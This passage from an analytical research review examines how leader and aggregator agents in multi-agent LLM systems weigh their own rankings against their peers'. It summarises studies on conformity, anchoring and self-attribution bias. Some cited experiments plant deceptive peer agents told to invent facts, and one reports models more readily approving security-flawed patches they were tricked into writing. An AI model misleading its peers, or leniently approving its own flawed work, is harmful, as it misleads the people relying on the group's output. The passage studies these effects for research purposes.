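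That could mean the chair gave its colleagues too little weight, or that their objections didn't justify a different ruling. The study can't show which, because Bai and colleagues didn't treat the published treatment as the correct answer. They define "bias" as a shift away from the neutral chair's rulings, and the neutral chair may have been wrong. The deputy's prompt also changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

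### A hub with a fixed self-weight

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, did measure accuracy. They used 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In their star network, six agents each send a central agent, the hub, a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The hub reads these and gives its own verdict and confidence. A formula then combines all seven:

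score = [*α* *p*ₕ*y*ₕ + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ] / [*α* *p*ₕ + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ].

Here *y* is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", *p* is confidence, *h* is the hub, and the sums run over the six peers. The group's verdict is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The researchers set *α*, which they call self-weighting, but it isn't the hub's self-weight in the sense used here, because it balances one hub against the sum of six peers. If everyone is equally confident, the hub's share of the result is

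*α* / (*α* + 6(1 − *α*)).

An *α* of 0.75 therefore gives the hub a self-weight of one third. It can overrule four opponents but not five, whereas in an ordinary vote of seven, four opponents would win. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| *α* | Hub's self-weight at equal confidence | Accuracy of the final verdict | Average accuracy of the peers | Peers agreeing with the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
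| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was highest at an *α* of 0.75, as it was with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. Taken at face value, this result means that the hub's verdict should have had more than an equal one-seventh share of the weight, but much less than all of it.

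The last two columns cast doubt on this. The peers answer before the hub does and never see *α*, so their accuracy should be about the same in every row, but it rises by 12 points from the first row to the fourth, almost as much as the hub's 13. Agreement with the peers is lowest in the first row, where it should be near its highest because only their votes count. Something besides the hub's weight must have differed between the rows, so I wouldn't read one third as an estimate of the warranted weight.

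That figure also overstates the influence of the hub's own opinion, because the hub had read its peers' reports before giving its verdict.

Because the formula sets the weight, these runs can't show what weight a hub would choose. Han and colleagues also ran a version without the formula, in which the agents relied only on the text of each other's reports. GPT-4o's accuracy in that version was 0.71. This setup is closer to how a leader agent works, but there is no verdict from before the hub read the reports, so we can't estimate its self-weight.

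In another test, half of the network ran on the hub's model and half on a different one. The hub agreed more with the peers that shared its model in all six pairings, at 80% to 88% against 69% to 78%. Han and colleagues suggest that the hub was more receptive to reasoning like its own. GPT-4o peers were more often right than GPT-3.5 peers, yet a GPT-3.5 hub agreed with them 69% of the time and with its GPT-3.5 peers 81% of the time, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. But shared errors could, since a hub that ignored its peers' reports would still agree more with copies of itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record the hub's verdict before it read any reports, then check whether reading them moved it closer to the peers that shared its model.

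### A decider among misleading peers

Ko and colleagues avoided the problem of shared errors by choosing the wrong answers themselves. Their representative agent received five peers' answers in random order, each normally with a one-sentence reason. The researchers had instructed some of these peers to argue for the same wrong option and to invent facts if necessary. In one version of the prompt, they asked the representative to "gather and integrate the perspectives of all agents". The representative did not answer beforehand, though the researchers separately measured how well each model did alone.

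The table gives the percentage of correct final answers by the number of misleading peers. The ambiguous questions are about a short text that doesn't contain enough information to answer them, and the correct response is to say so.

| Decider and task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about gender | 97 | 98 | 96 | 83 | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, science and mathematics | 54 | 51 | 48 | 41 | 29 | 20 |
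| o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race | 99 | 99 | 99 | 67 | 55 | 28 |

GPT-4o answered 96% of the gender questions correctly on its own, so with five misleading peers it got questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The reasoning model o4-mini, whose misleading peers ran on GPT-4o, did only somewhat better.

More capable peers misled the decider more. On a set of difficult exam questions, a Qwen2.5 7B decider scored 30% with three misleading peers that ran on the same model, and 23% when the peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that peers from the decider's own model family are especially persuasive. Qwen2.5 14B misled the 7B decider slightly more than GPT-4o did on the exam questions, but GPT-4o misled it more on questions about social bias. These results weakly support the idea that Han and colleagues' hub favoured agents like itself.

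Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy also fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer when a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Length might similarly bias a leader toward its own answer if it rereads its full reasoning next to one-line summaries from its peers.

These drops don't prove that the decider gave its peers too much weight in general. The researchers made sure that the misleading peers were wrong, which creates the same problem as judging a leader only on tasks where its prior ranking was bad. The decider had no warning that anyone was lying, and its prompt told it to answer based on the other agents' responses. Listening to honest peers also helped, as GPT-4o scored 47% in science and mathematics by itself and 54% with five honest peers.

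### What could reconcile the results

Choi and colleagues' titled agents conformed less than untitled ones, while Ko and colleagues' deciders abandoned answers they would have got right alone. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did both. The designs differed in other ways:

| Agent | What it had to do | Others it heard from | Correct answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
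| Agent with a title | Discuss and score two texts | One | No |
| Chair | Rule on a case | Six | No |
| Hub | Judge a claim on its merits | Six | Yes |
| Representative agent | Integrate the answers | Five | Yes |

One likely factor is whether the agent has already committed to an answer, which the representative agent had not. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents working on an audit had already made an estimate when someone challenged it. GPT-6 Astra didn't change its estimate in any of 72 trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its estimate in 11% of trials. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate in 72%, so the tendency to keep an estimate isn't universal even among current models. When the agents kept their estimates, they usually explained that the challenge contained no new evidence.

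That is a reasonable response to bare disagreement, but it could mislead a leader that pools rankings. A peer's ranking can be evidence even without reasons, because the peer worked on the task independently. A leader that treats three such rankings as three unsupported objections will give them too little weight. However, the audit experiment doesn't isolate the effect of commitment. Measuring how much the earlier answer mattered would require a comparison with agents that had made no estimate.

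*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) reports that confident agents stuck more closely to their initial beliefs, and that more competent agents tended to have more influence. If a leader's confidence tracks its accuracy, some of its resistance to changing its position is warranted.

How the agent's job is described probably matters too. Ko and colleagues asked for integration, while Choi and colleagues assigned a title and let the agents talk. When Bai and colleagues changed their chair's persona, it went from almost never operating immediately to almost always doing so. A leader agent that has to pool rankings receives both a title, which may make it more independent, and an instruction to listen. None of these experiments varied the title and the instruction separately.

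The third factor is how united the peers are. The titled agent faced only one other opinion, while GPT-4o had five peers in the gender questions. It was still right 83% of the time when three of them misled it, but only 17% of the time when all five did. The peers' final answers may also have a separate effect, since *How to Train a Leader* notes that including them sometimes biased a trained leader toward wrong conclusions.

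Peers can agree on where some items rank but not others. A leader might move route A to first place because every peer put it there, but keep its own order for the routes on which they disagree. A single self-weight would average these two behaviors. An observer could instead fit one self-weight for the items on which the peers agree and another for the rest, and compare each with its own warranted weight, since close agreement among independent peers is often a good reason to defer to them.

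## Do agents without authority favour their own answers or their peers'?

A leader's role can explain its self-bias only if the same model favours its own answers less when it has no role. If a model gives its own ranking a weight of 0.6 as an ordinary group member, when 0.25 would be fair, it would presumably do the same as leader. Experiments on agents of equal standing can show how much models favour their own answers without the role. In most of these experiments, models deferred to their peers or compromised with them, but the extent depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

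### Copies of one model in debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, set up debates between five copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question alone, then read its own answer and one peer's, both with reasoning, and answered again. When the two answers differed, the agent could switch to the peer's, repeat its own or choose a third. The researchers call the share of switches conformity and the share of repeats obstinacy.

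An agent that switches to its peer's answer may be deferring, or it may have half believed that answer already. To separate the two, the researchers model the agent as a Bayesian with some belief in each possible answer. After reading both answers, the agent adds a weight *w*ₛ to its belief in its own answer and *w*ₚ to its belief in its peer's. It then picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total belief.

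Say the agent named B as the fastest route and its peer named A. The agent starts with 3 units of belief in B and 2 in A, then adds 1 for its own answer and 4 for the peer's:

obstinacy = (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.40, conformity = (2 + 4) / 10 = 0.60.

Without labels to tell it which answer is its own, the agent has to treat both alike. If it adds the same 5 units in equal parts, obstinacy becomes 0.55 and conformity 0.45. The gap between conformity and obstinacy is therefore +0.20 with labels and −0.10 without them. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the difference between those gaps:

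coefficient = (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ) / total belief = (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.30.

A positive coefficient means that the labels pushed the agent toward its peer, and a negative one means that they pushed it toward itself. Nobody can observe the weights directly, so the researchers ran each debate with and without labels and subtracted one gap from the other. They got these coefficients:

| Model | Graduate-level science | Professional medicine | Sentence completion | Grade-school maths |
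|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Eighteen of the 20 values are positive, so sycophancy toward peers was far more common than a bias toward the agent's own answer. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and repeated its own in 19%. Both negative values come from Mistral 7B, and only the one for maths is large. On maths, the model repeated its own answer in 54% of disagreements and switched to its peer's in 23%. All five models are small, open and now old.

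When two copies of a model disagree, neither is more likely to be right, so an even split would be fair. For the same reason, Qwen's habit of switching doesn't lower its accuracy on average. An agent that always took its peer's answer would be right as often as one that never did, though it would miss any chance to learn from the reasoning. The balance matters more for rankings, because averaging two rankings can cancel some of the errors in each, and a leader loses that benefit if its self-weight is too high or too low.

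The coefficient may also reflect more than identity. The labelled prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, while the unlabelled one shuffled them. A model that favoured the answer it read last would therefore get a positive coefficient even if authorship had no effect on its choice. The labelled prompt also introduced the peer's answer with "Based on the following other agents' opinions" and then told the agent to consider "these agents' opinions". An agent could reasonably take that as an instruction to give the peer more weight.

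A leader usually has several peers. When Qwen2.5 7B faced four peers that disagreed with it, its coefficient fell on all four benchmarks. The agent could see how many peers disagreed with it with or without labels, so the subtraction removes most of the majority's influence and leaves only what the labels add. The lower coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the agent gave way less often. The coefficient rose in a second round of debate and was lower when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and programmer.

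The personas also allowed a rough test of whether agents defer to expertise. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B agents followed a peer called a doctor in 52% of cases and one called an assistant in 64%. These percentages match 12 of 23 cases and 9 of 14, so the difference could easily be chance. The two personas were also about equally accurate, so agents had little reason to prefer the doctor.

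### Teams that average away their expert

In their survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues made one of the four agents much better than the rest by giving it the official experts' reasoning about every item. In one condition, nobody told the others who had it. In another, the program named the expert and gave the instruction quoted earlier, to adopt that agent's whole ranking as a baseline. The teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or two of each.

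| Task | Expert named? | Team's L1 error | Expert's L1 error alone | Team's excess over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | No | 25.1 | 15.0 | 78.7% |
| Moon | Yes | 25.4 | 14.8 | 81.8% |
| Lost at Sea | No | 31.8 | 21.4 | 55.6% |
| Lost at Sea | Yes | 30.6 | 20.0 | 58.6% |

(The last column averages the excess over individual runs, so it differs a little from the ratio of the two averages.)

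Naming the expert made almost no difference. On Lost at Sea, the excess rose from 55.6% to 58.6% even though the team's error fell slightly, because the expert's error also fell. All of these changes are within the noise. In a third task, ranking four candidates for student president, naming the expert seemed to help, as the excess fell from 98.7% to 73.5%.

When all four agents had the experts' reasoning, the team's error was 16.2 on the Moon task and 19.1 on Lost at Sea, about the same as a single expert's. The team did worse than the expert only when three of its four members knew less, so the discussion itself wasn't the problem.

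Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in transcripts of discussions where the team knew who the expert was. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. A non-expert agreed that these were valid points but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

On the Moon task, teams whose non-experts proposed more such compromises finished further behind the expert (*r* = 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while teams whose non-experts deferred more finished closer to the expert (*r* = −0.44). The gap was also larger when the expert conceded more often (*r* = 0.58). The student election task showed the same pattern, but the correlations for Lost at Sea were too weak to rule out chance. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the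 errors, because teams whose members started further apart had more to compromise about and were probably also more likely to end up with a poor ranking.

Averaging was a failure here because the expert deserved much more than an equal share. Suppose the expert's error variance is a quarter of each non-expert's and all their errors are independent. By the earlier formula, the expert's ranking then warrants a weight of

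(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.57,

while an equal average gives it 0.25. If the expert were the leader and its prompt said to average the four rankings, a self-weight of 0.25 would be exact obedience. If the prompt asked for the best ranking, 0.25 would be far too low, which is the opposite of self-bias.

The experts that changed their rankings to suit their teammates are the closest match in these teams to a leader with a good ranking of its own. They made these changes even though the program had identified the expert's ranking to everyone as the most accurate. But unlike a leader that issues the ranking alone, an expert with one vote in four has to win over its teammates, and conceding a few places may be a sensible way to do that.

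Stronger wording did increase deference. Pappu and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimiser to rewrite the instruction for the Moon task, and the new version described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap to the expert's own error of 13.6, although the agents still didn't fully comply with a plain instruction. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that deliberation is the bottleneck. The result is also evidence that the weight an agent gives to a ranking depends heavily on how the prompt describes it.

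Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did better on question-and-answer benchmarks. When the program named an expert for each question, the team beat its best single member on four of the five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the team scored 36% and its best member 29%. But the program had picked the expert by checking who was right, so a team that always deferred would have scored 47.5%. These models still gave too little weight to an agent they had good reason to follow.

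Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents. In all three tasks, larger teams fell further behind their expert, whether or not the program had named the expert. This would be expected if members tend toward an equal average, because each added agent reduces the expert's share. In a separate test, one member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team. The damage was small, which averaging would also explain, because it limits any one member's influence.

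### How far a model moves toward one peer

The debates and the survival teams show whether agents gave way, but not how far they moved. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how far eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, moved in a single update. The models judged 45 claims, which included facts (octopuses have three hearts), popular myths (goldfish remember things for only three seconds) and open questions. The program wrote a percentage into the model's side of the chat, as if the model had already stated it, then reported another participant's percentage and asked for an update.

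Dhayalkar calls the resulting measure the realised weight:

*λ* = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate).

*λ* is the "weight of advice" from research on human forecasters, so the self-weight is 1 − *λ*. Suppose a model's estimate is 20% and its peer's is 80%. If the model moves to 50%, *λ* is 0.5. If it moves past the peer's estimate to 92%, *λ* is 1.2. If it drops to 14%, *λ* is −0.1 and the self-weight is 1.1.

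When the two estimates were at least 30 points apart, the models moved away from the peer's in 4.7% of exchanges for Mistral 7B and 24.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Much of this movement may be unrelated to the peer rather than a sign of extreme stubbornness, because the models also changed their estimates when the program reported no peer and only asked them to reconsider. Across all exchanges, the new estimate fell outside the range between the old one and the peer's in 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Counting only cases that went against the model's drift without a peer, the share was 4% to 38%.

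The planted estimates probably explain part of this drift. Suppose the program plants a model's estimate for the goldfish myth at 50%, and a peer then gives 80%. If the model has learned that the claim is false, it may answer 35%. This gives a *λ* of −0.5, but the model has returned towards its own view more than it has reacted against the peer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this explanation, since symmetric exchanges raised its average estimate by 19 points on true claims and lowered it by 9 on false ones. The results for the smallest Qwen model are not, because its average estimate rose by about 24 points on both.

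A planted estimate is a little like the false label in the swap test. It appears in the chat as the model's own but didn't come from the model's knowledge, so a low weight on it doesn't show how firmly the model would hold an opinion it had worked out itself. The drift also resembles the behaviour of a leader that solves the task again when told to pool. Dhayalkar's control without a peer serves the same purpose as the fresh ranking in the test for such a leader.

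The peer's wording changed *λ* for most models even when the number stayed the same. Dhayalkar compared plain, confident, hesitant, and long but neutral statements, and found that length alone didn't explain the differences. A leader that receives its peers' reasons will also receive their tone, which may affect how much weight it gives them.

Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds in several layouts, including a star with one agent in the centre. Changing the layout moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. The central agent was not told that it was in charge, and a central position alone seems to have little effect on the group's final belief. The comparison did not measure how much weight the central agent gave itself.

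Dhayalkar's simulations applied the measured moves to 10,000 agents. Even when a tenth of the agents held a fixed opinion for 30 rounds, the average final opinion moved by no more than 15 points. Each model's own drift had more influence than the fixed agents. In the averaging model described earlier, by contrast, the whole group eventually adopts the ranking of a leader that never changes it.

### Why the same advice can help or hurt

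Whether yielding is a mistake depends on how well the agent would have done alone. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this with over ten million trials on 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They recorded how likely each model was to give various answers to a problem before and after showing it a suggested answer.

Their theory has two parts. The suggestion gives the suggested answer a push, and the model also discounts the preferences it had before. If *q* is the probability of an answer before the suggestion and *p* the probability afterwards, then

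*p* ∝ *q*ᵏ × push,

where the push applies only to the suggested answer. (The measurements show some of it leaking to nearby answers.) The exponent *k* is the prior weight. A rational agent has a *k* of 1, because new evidence is no reason to forget the old. It isn't a share of the total, as the self-weight is.

Suppose a model calculating 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, initially assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137. A calculator then returns 137, a result four times as likely if 137 is correct as if 127 is. A rational agent would still favour 127 by 9 to 4. With a *k* of 0.4, the initial odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9⁰·⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, so the agent favours 137 by 4 to 2.4 and adopts the wrong answer.

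On arithmetic problems, *k* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, and every model gave its own earlier view too little weight. Models discounted their own view more when the suggestion came from a tool than when it came from a user, and they adopted wrong answers more readily when the user wrote "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe". A peer's ranking that a program pastes into the prompt is neither a tool's output nor quite a user's opinion, so how much models would discount their own view in response to one is an open question.

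Models were also much more likely to adopt mistakes that they were inclined to make themselves. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials when someone else suggested it, but other, comparable wrong answers in only 6%. This is a serious problem for a leader whose peers run on the same model, because their errors are likely to be the ones it adopts most readily. Such a leader could score well on a test for self-bias and still reinforce its own mistakes.

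The models adopted suggestions that they could recognise as wrong. On logic puzzles, they used 93% to 100% of the invalid suggestions that they had rejected when asked only to check them. A leader may therefore move toward a peer's ranking even when it can explain what is wrong with that ranking.

The most important result for a leader is that the effect of a wrong suggestion depends on the model's competence. Kawada and Kellis estimated a model's competence on each problem from repeated attempts without any suggestion. A suggestion that was wrong but close raised the model's success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it could almost never solve alone, but lowered it from 76% to 22% on problems it usually solved.

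A source is therefore not simply good or bad. Let *G* be the model's accuracy alone, *P*₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and *P*₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the source helps only if the source is right more often than

(*G* − *P*₋) / (*P*₊ − *P*₋).

If a correct suggestion would raise the accuracy of the model at 76% to 95%, and a wrong one would lower it to 22%, the source has to be right (0.76 − 0.22) / (0.95 − 0.22) = 74% of the time for the model to break even. For the model at 0.4%, this threshold is below zero, so even a source that is always slightly wrong improves its answers. In all nine arithmetic models, the threshold ranged from about zero on hard problems to at least 95% on easier ones. No fixed level of trust in a source was best across the whole range.

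These thresholds partly reflect the models' poor use of evidence, since more evidence would never make a rational agent do worse on average. But the warranted weight would vary even for a leader that used evidence perfectly, because it depends on how the leader's errors compare with its peers' on each task. A leader with a constant self-weight of 0.4 might look well calibrated over a hundred tasks while giving its own ranking too much weight on the hard ones and too little on the easy ones. To detect this, an observer can have the leader rank the items several times beforehand, group the tasks by how accurate those attempts were, and compare the self-weight with the warranted weight in each group.

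### What to expect from a leader

These results suggest that most leaders would give their own rankings about an equal share of the weight, or less, if the role had no effect. A fitted self-weight of 0.6 in a group of four equally good agents would clearly depart from that baseline, and the role would be one of the first explanations to check. Mistral 7B was one exception, as it favoured its own answers in maths but hardly at all in medicine, so an observer has to measure the baseline with the same model on the same task.

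The evidence for this baseline is also weakest for the models that designers would use today, because the debates, the survival tasks and the measurements of single moves used small or old models. In the earlier audit experiment, GPT-6 Astra never gave way. If current models generally hold on to their answers more firmly, a leader with a high self-weight may be behaving just as it would as an ordinary member.

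None of these agents had to answer on anyone else's behalf. They revised their own opinions or argued over a joint ranking, whereas a leader that pools rankings needn't do either. None of the experiments isolates what a leader does with several complete rankings at once, because the survival teams mixed ranking with negotiation and the other three experiments used single answers or percentages.

A simple experiment could compare the two roles directly. In both versions, the program would give a model the same four prior rankings, in the same order, and tell it to pool them. In one version, the prompt would say that the model leads the group and that its ranking will be final. In the other, it would say that all four agents are pooling the same rankings and that a program will combine their results. Since only the role would change, any consistent difference in the fitted self-weight would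 come from it.

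## Why would an agent told to pool still lean on its own ranking?

Comparing the two roles would show whether leadership raises the self-weight, but not why an agent leans on its own ranking at all. There are at least six possible reasons, and a designer needs to know which applies, because deleting the leader's prior ranking from its context would address only some of them.

Asking a leader why it leaned on its own ranking is unreliable. When Kawada and Kellis changed a model's answer by intervening inside its network, the model's stated verdict on the suggestion could then change to match the new answer. A leader's account of why it kept CAEBD, its ranking in the worked example, may likewise be a product of the decision rather than its cause. An observer learns more by changing one feature of the prompt at a time and refitting the self-weight.

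### Commitment to an earlier answer

A chat model's context is a series of turns, some written by the user and some by the model. If the leader ranked the routes earlier in the same conversation, its ranking, CAEBD, appears in one of its own turns. The leader may treat that ranking as something it has already done and continue in a way that is consistent with it.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own turn. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the experiment with the clearest right answers, a model wrote a patch for a software bug and rated how correct the patch was. The patch appeared in the user's message as an unlabelled proposal, in the model's own previous turn, or in the same response as the rating. The project's own software tests showed which patches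 worked.

When the patch was in the user's message, a working patch had a 99% chance of being rated above a broken one. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one response, mainly because models rated their broken patches higher. Ratings of working patches changed less. In another test, the patches contained security holes that someone had tricked the model into adding. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. More hidden reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help.

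When the patch stayed in the user's message, telling a model that it had written the patch, or that another model had, typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

The bias on code seems to arise only when a patch appears in an earlier turn and has content that the model would have produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier output, it still separated working patches from broken ones 99% of the time. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the model that rated a patch had also written it. A ranking of five letters has much less to recognise than a patch, so it's hard to predict how strong the effect would be for a leader. In multiple-choice tests, which are closer to ranking, models did raise their rating of the option they had just selected.

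*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* tests whether a model sticks with its own answer after seeing another model's, a comparison none of these models had to make. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then read another model's answer and stated accuracy before making a final choice. In half of the conditions, the program replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The first answer was a single letter, with no reasoning or recognisable style, so the effect must come from seeing the answer itself.

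Some of that difference may only reflect reduced randomness. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model that isn't shown its first answer will sometimes pick the other option by chance. When Gemma was shown its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

These findings affect the swap test, which labels a peer's ranking "your ranking" in a fresh context. If commitment depends on turns more than on labels, a committed leader could pass that test, so the observer should also try a version that inserts the peer's ranking into the leader's own earlier turn. Unlike the other explanations, commitment predicts that moving CAEBD, word for word, out of the leader's turn and into the user's message as one of four unlabelled rankings should lower the self-weight, even if the leader's reasons move with it.

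### Attachment to a choice

An agent that has chosen an option may also start to interpret the evidence about it more favorably, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Suppose the notes on route C say it passes through the old town, which could mean a shorter distance or narrower streets. A leader that has already ranked C first may think of the shorter distance, but think of the narrower streets if the same note is about a route it ranked last.

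In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models, all now old, for choice-supportive bias. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent read the decision and explained what the neutral traits meant. GPT-4o then scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models explained the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and every model explained the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

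Some of this gap could be consistency rather than bias, since a model that likes a supposedly neutral trait has a reason to choose the candidate who has it. A small change in wording addresses this objection. When the prompt described the candidate as "chosen by you" instead of "chosen", the average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one. The gap between them grew by about half, from 3.9 points to 5.8.

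The paper's figures for the spread of these scores are probably standard deviations, in which case the change is too large to be chance. The paper calls them standard errors, which would make the change look like noise, but a standard error of 2.09 is impossible on a scale from −5 to 5 with 50 runs, the number in the main experiment.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the bias grows when agents perceive themselves to be in control. That is relevant to a leader, but the phrase "by you" only tells the agent that it made a past choice, without giving it power over the next one. The second agent hadn't made the choice, so the words alone were enough to produce the bias. This seems to conflict with the finding that naming the author of a patch hardly mattered. One plausible reason is that a patch either works or doesn't, while a neutral trait has no correct interpretation, so a label can influence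 the judgement more.

In a separate memory test of 17 models, most were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than about those of options they had rejected, even though the full descriptions were still in their context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family.

Attachment can keep the self-weight high only if the leader has something to interpret. If attachment is the cause, the self-weight should be highest when the notes and the peers' reasons are ambiguous, and should fall when the prompt contains only rankings. Commitment would raise the self-weight by about the same amount in both cases.

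### Familiarity

The leader's model generated its ranking from its own probabilities, so it is likely to rate that ranking as more plausible than the peers' rankings, even if the prompt doesn't identify its source. For written text, Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. Judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity under that model.

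Kawada and Kellis's comparison of Gemma's typical and untypical mistakes suggests that the same holds for answers. This isn't necessarily an error, because a rational leader should prefer a ranking that it has good reason to think likely. It would be an error to count the same judgement twice, but the low prior weights in those experiments suggest that leaders don't do this.

However, a leader could count its judgement twice even with a low prior weight, because the prompt lists its own ranking as if it were another piece of evidence. Suppose the leader considers CAEBD twice as likely as ABCDE, and then a peer submits ABCDE. If that submission should triple the odds of ABCDE against CAEBD, a rational leader now favours ABCDE by 3 to 2. Seeing its own ranking in the prompt should not change those odds, because the leader's initial preference for CAEBD already reflects that judgement.

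Now suppose the leader has a prior weight of 0.5 and gives both listed rankings the same push of 3. Its initial odds of 2 to 1 shrink to 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.4 to 1, and the two pushes cancel:

(1.4 × 3) / (1 × 3) = 1.4.

The leader keeps CAEBD, although it has discounted its earlier view. The published experiments don't test this case directly, because the suggestions came from a tool or a user, not from a list that included the model's own answer. But the example shows how the low prior weights could be consistent with a high self-weight.

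The effect of familiarity should depend on a ranking's content, regardless of where the program puts it. A different model reading the same four unlabelled rankings should favour whichever one most resembles the ranking it would have produced. A copy of the leader's model that has never ranked the routes should lean toward CAEBD as much as the leader does.

### Solving the task again

The last prediction would also hold if the leader solved the task again instead of pooling, because its own judgement would then influence the result even after the program had deleted CAEBD. There is some evidence that models do this in discussions.

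Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent ranked its top five diseases with probabilities and explained its first choice in two or three sentences. Over five more rounds, it read its own previous answer and one neighbour's, both with explanations, and ranked the diseases again. The researchers modelled each agent's probabilities as

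new = old + *α* × (neighbour's − old) + *β* × (anchor − old).

The anchor is a fixed belief that the agent never states directly, and *β* is the strength of its pull. Say that an agent and its neighbour both give COVID a probability of 0.60, while the agent's anchor is 0.95 and *β* is 0.35. The neighbour has no effect because the two agree, but the anchor moves the agent to

0.60 + 0.35 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.72.

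In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any agent's starting estimate. An average of the two stated opinions could not have exceeded 0.60.

The estimated pull toward the anchor was nearly the same in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36, but the anchor's position differed. For Llama, it was usually far from the agents' opening answers, and the statistical model with anchors explained 44% of the variation in movements in runs left out of the fit, compared with about 5% for those without anchors. Adding anchors did not improve the average accuracy of these predictions for Qwen3 32B, and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Those two models seemed to be drawn back to roughly where they began. Their behaviour therefore fits commitment as well as recomputation, because solving the same problem twice tends to give the same answer.

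Even for Llama, recomputation is only one possible explanation. If a patient has one of two diseases that were equally likely beforehand, and two doctors with independent evidence each think the same one is 60% likely, their combined confidence in it should be about 69%. An agent that treats its neighbour's agreement as fresh evidence will therefore become more confident than either agent was alone, even without a hidden belief. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge other weaknesses. They used ten cases, the estimates for individual agents were often indistinguishable from zero, and nobody has shown that the anchor corresponds to anything inside the model. The agents also always saw their own previous answers, so the experiment didn't test what happens when those answers are deleted.

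The latitude experiment hid Gemma's first answer, and Gemma still gave the same answer in 67.5% of trials. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the question itself brought back some of the model's original judgement.

Published prompts often invite an aggregator to redo the task. One in *CONCAT (2026)*, a system for assembling teams of agents, gives the model a multiple-choice question, tells it to choose the correct answer, and then lists the other agents' responses. The aggregator in *AutoAdapt (2026)*, which plans how to train models, combines proposals "using your own reasoning capabilities". Agents that follow these instructions closely will do a lot of their own solving as well as pooling. By contrast, the coordinating agent in *ODSA (2026)* never attempts the problem and can only accept a solution that another agent wrote. But the other agents run on the same model, so it may still accept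 whichever solution looks most familiar.

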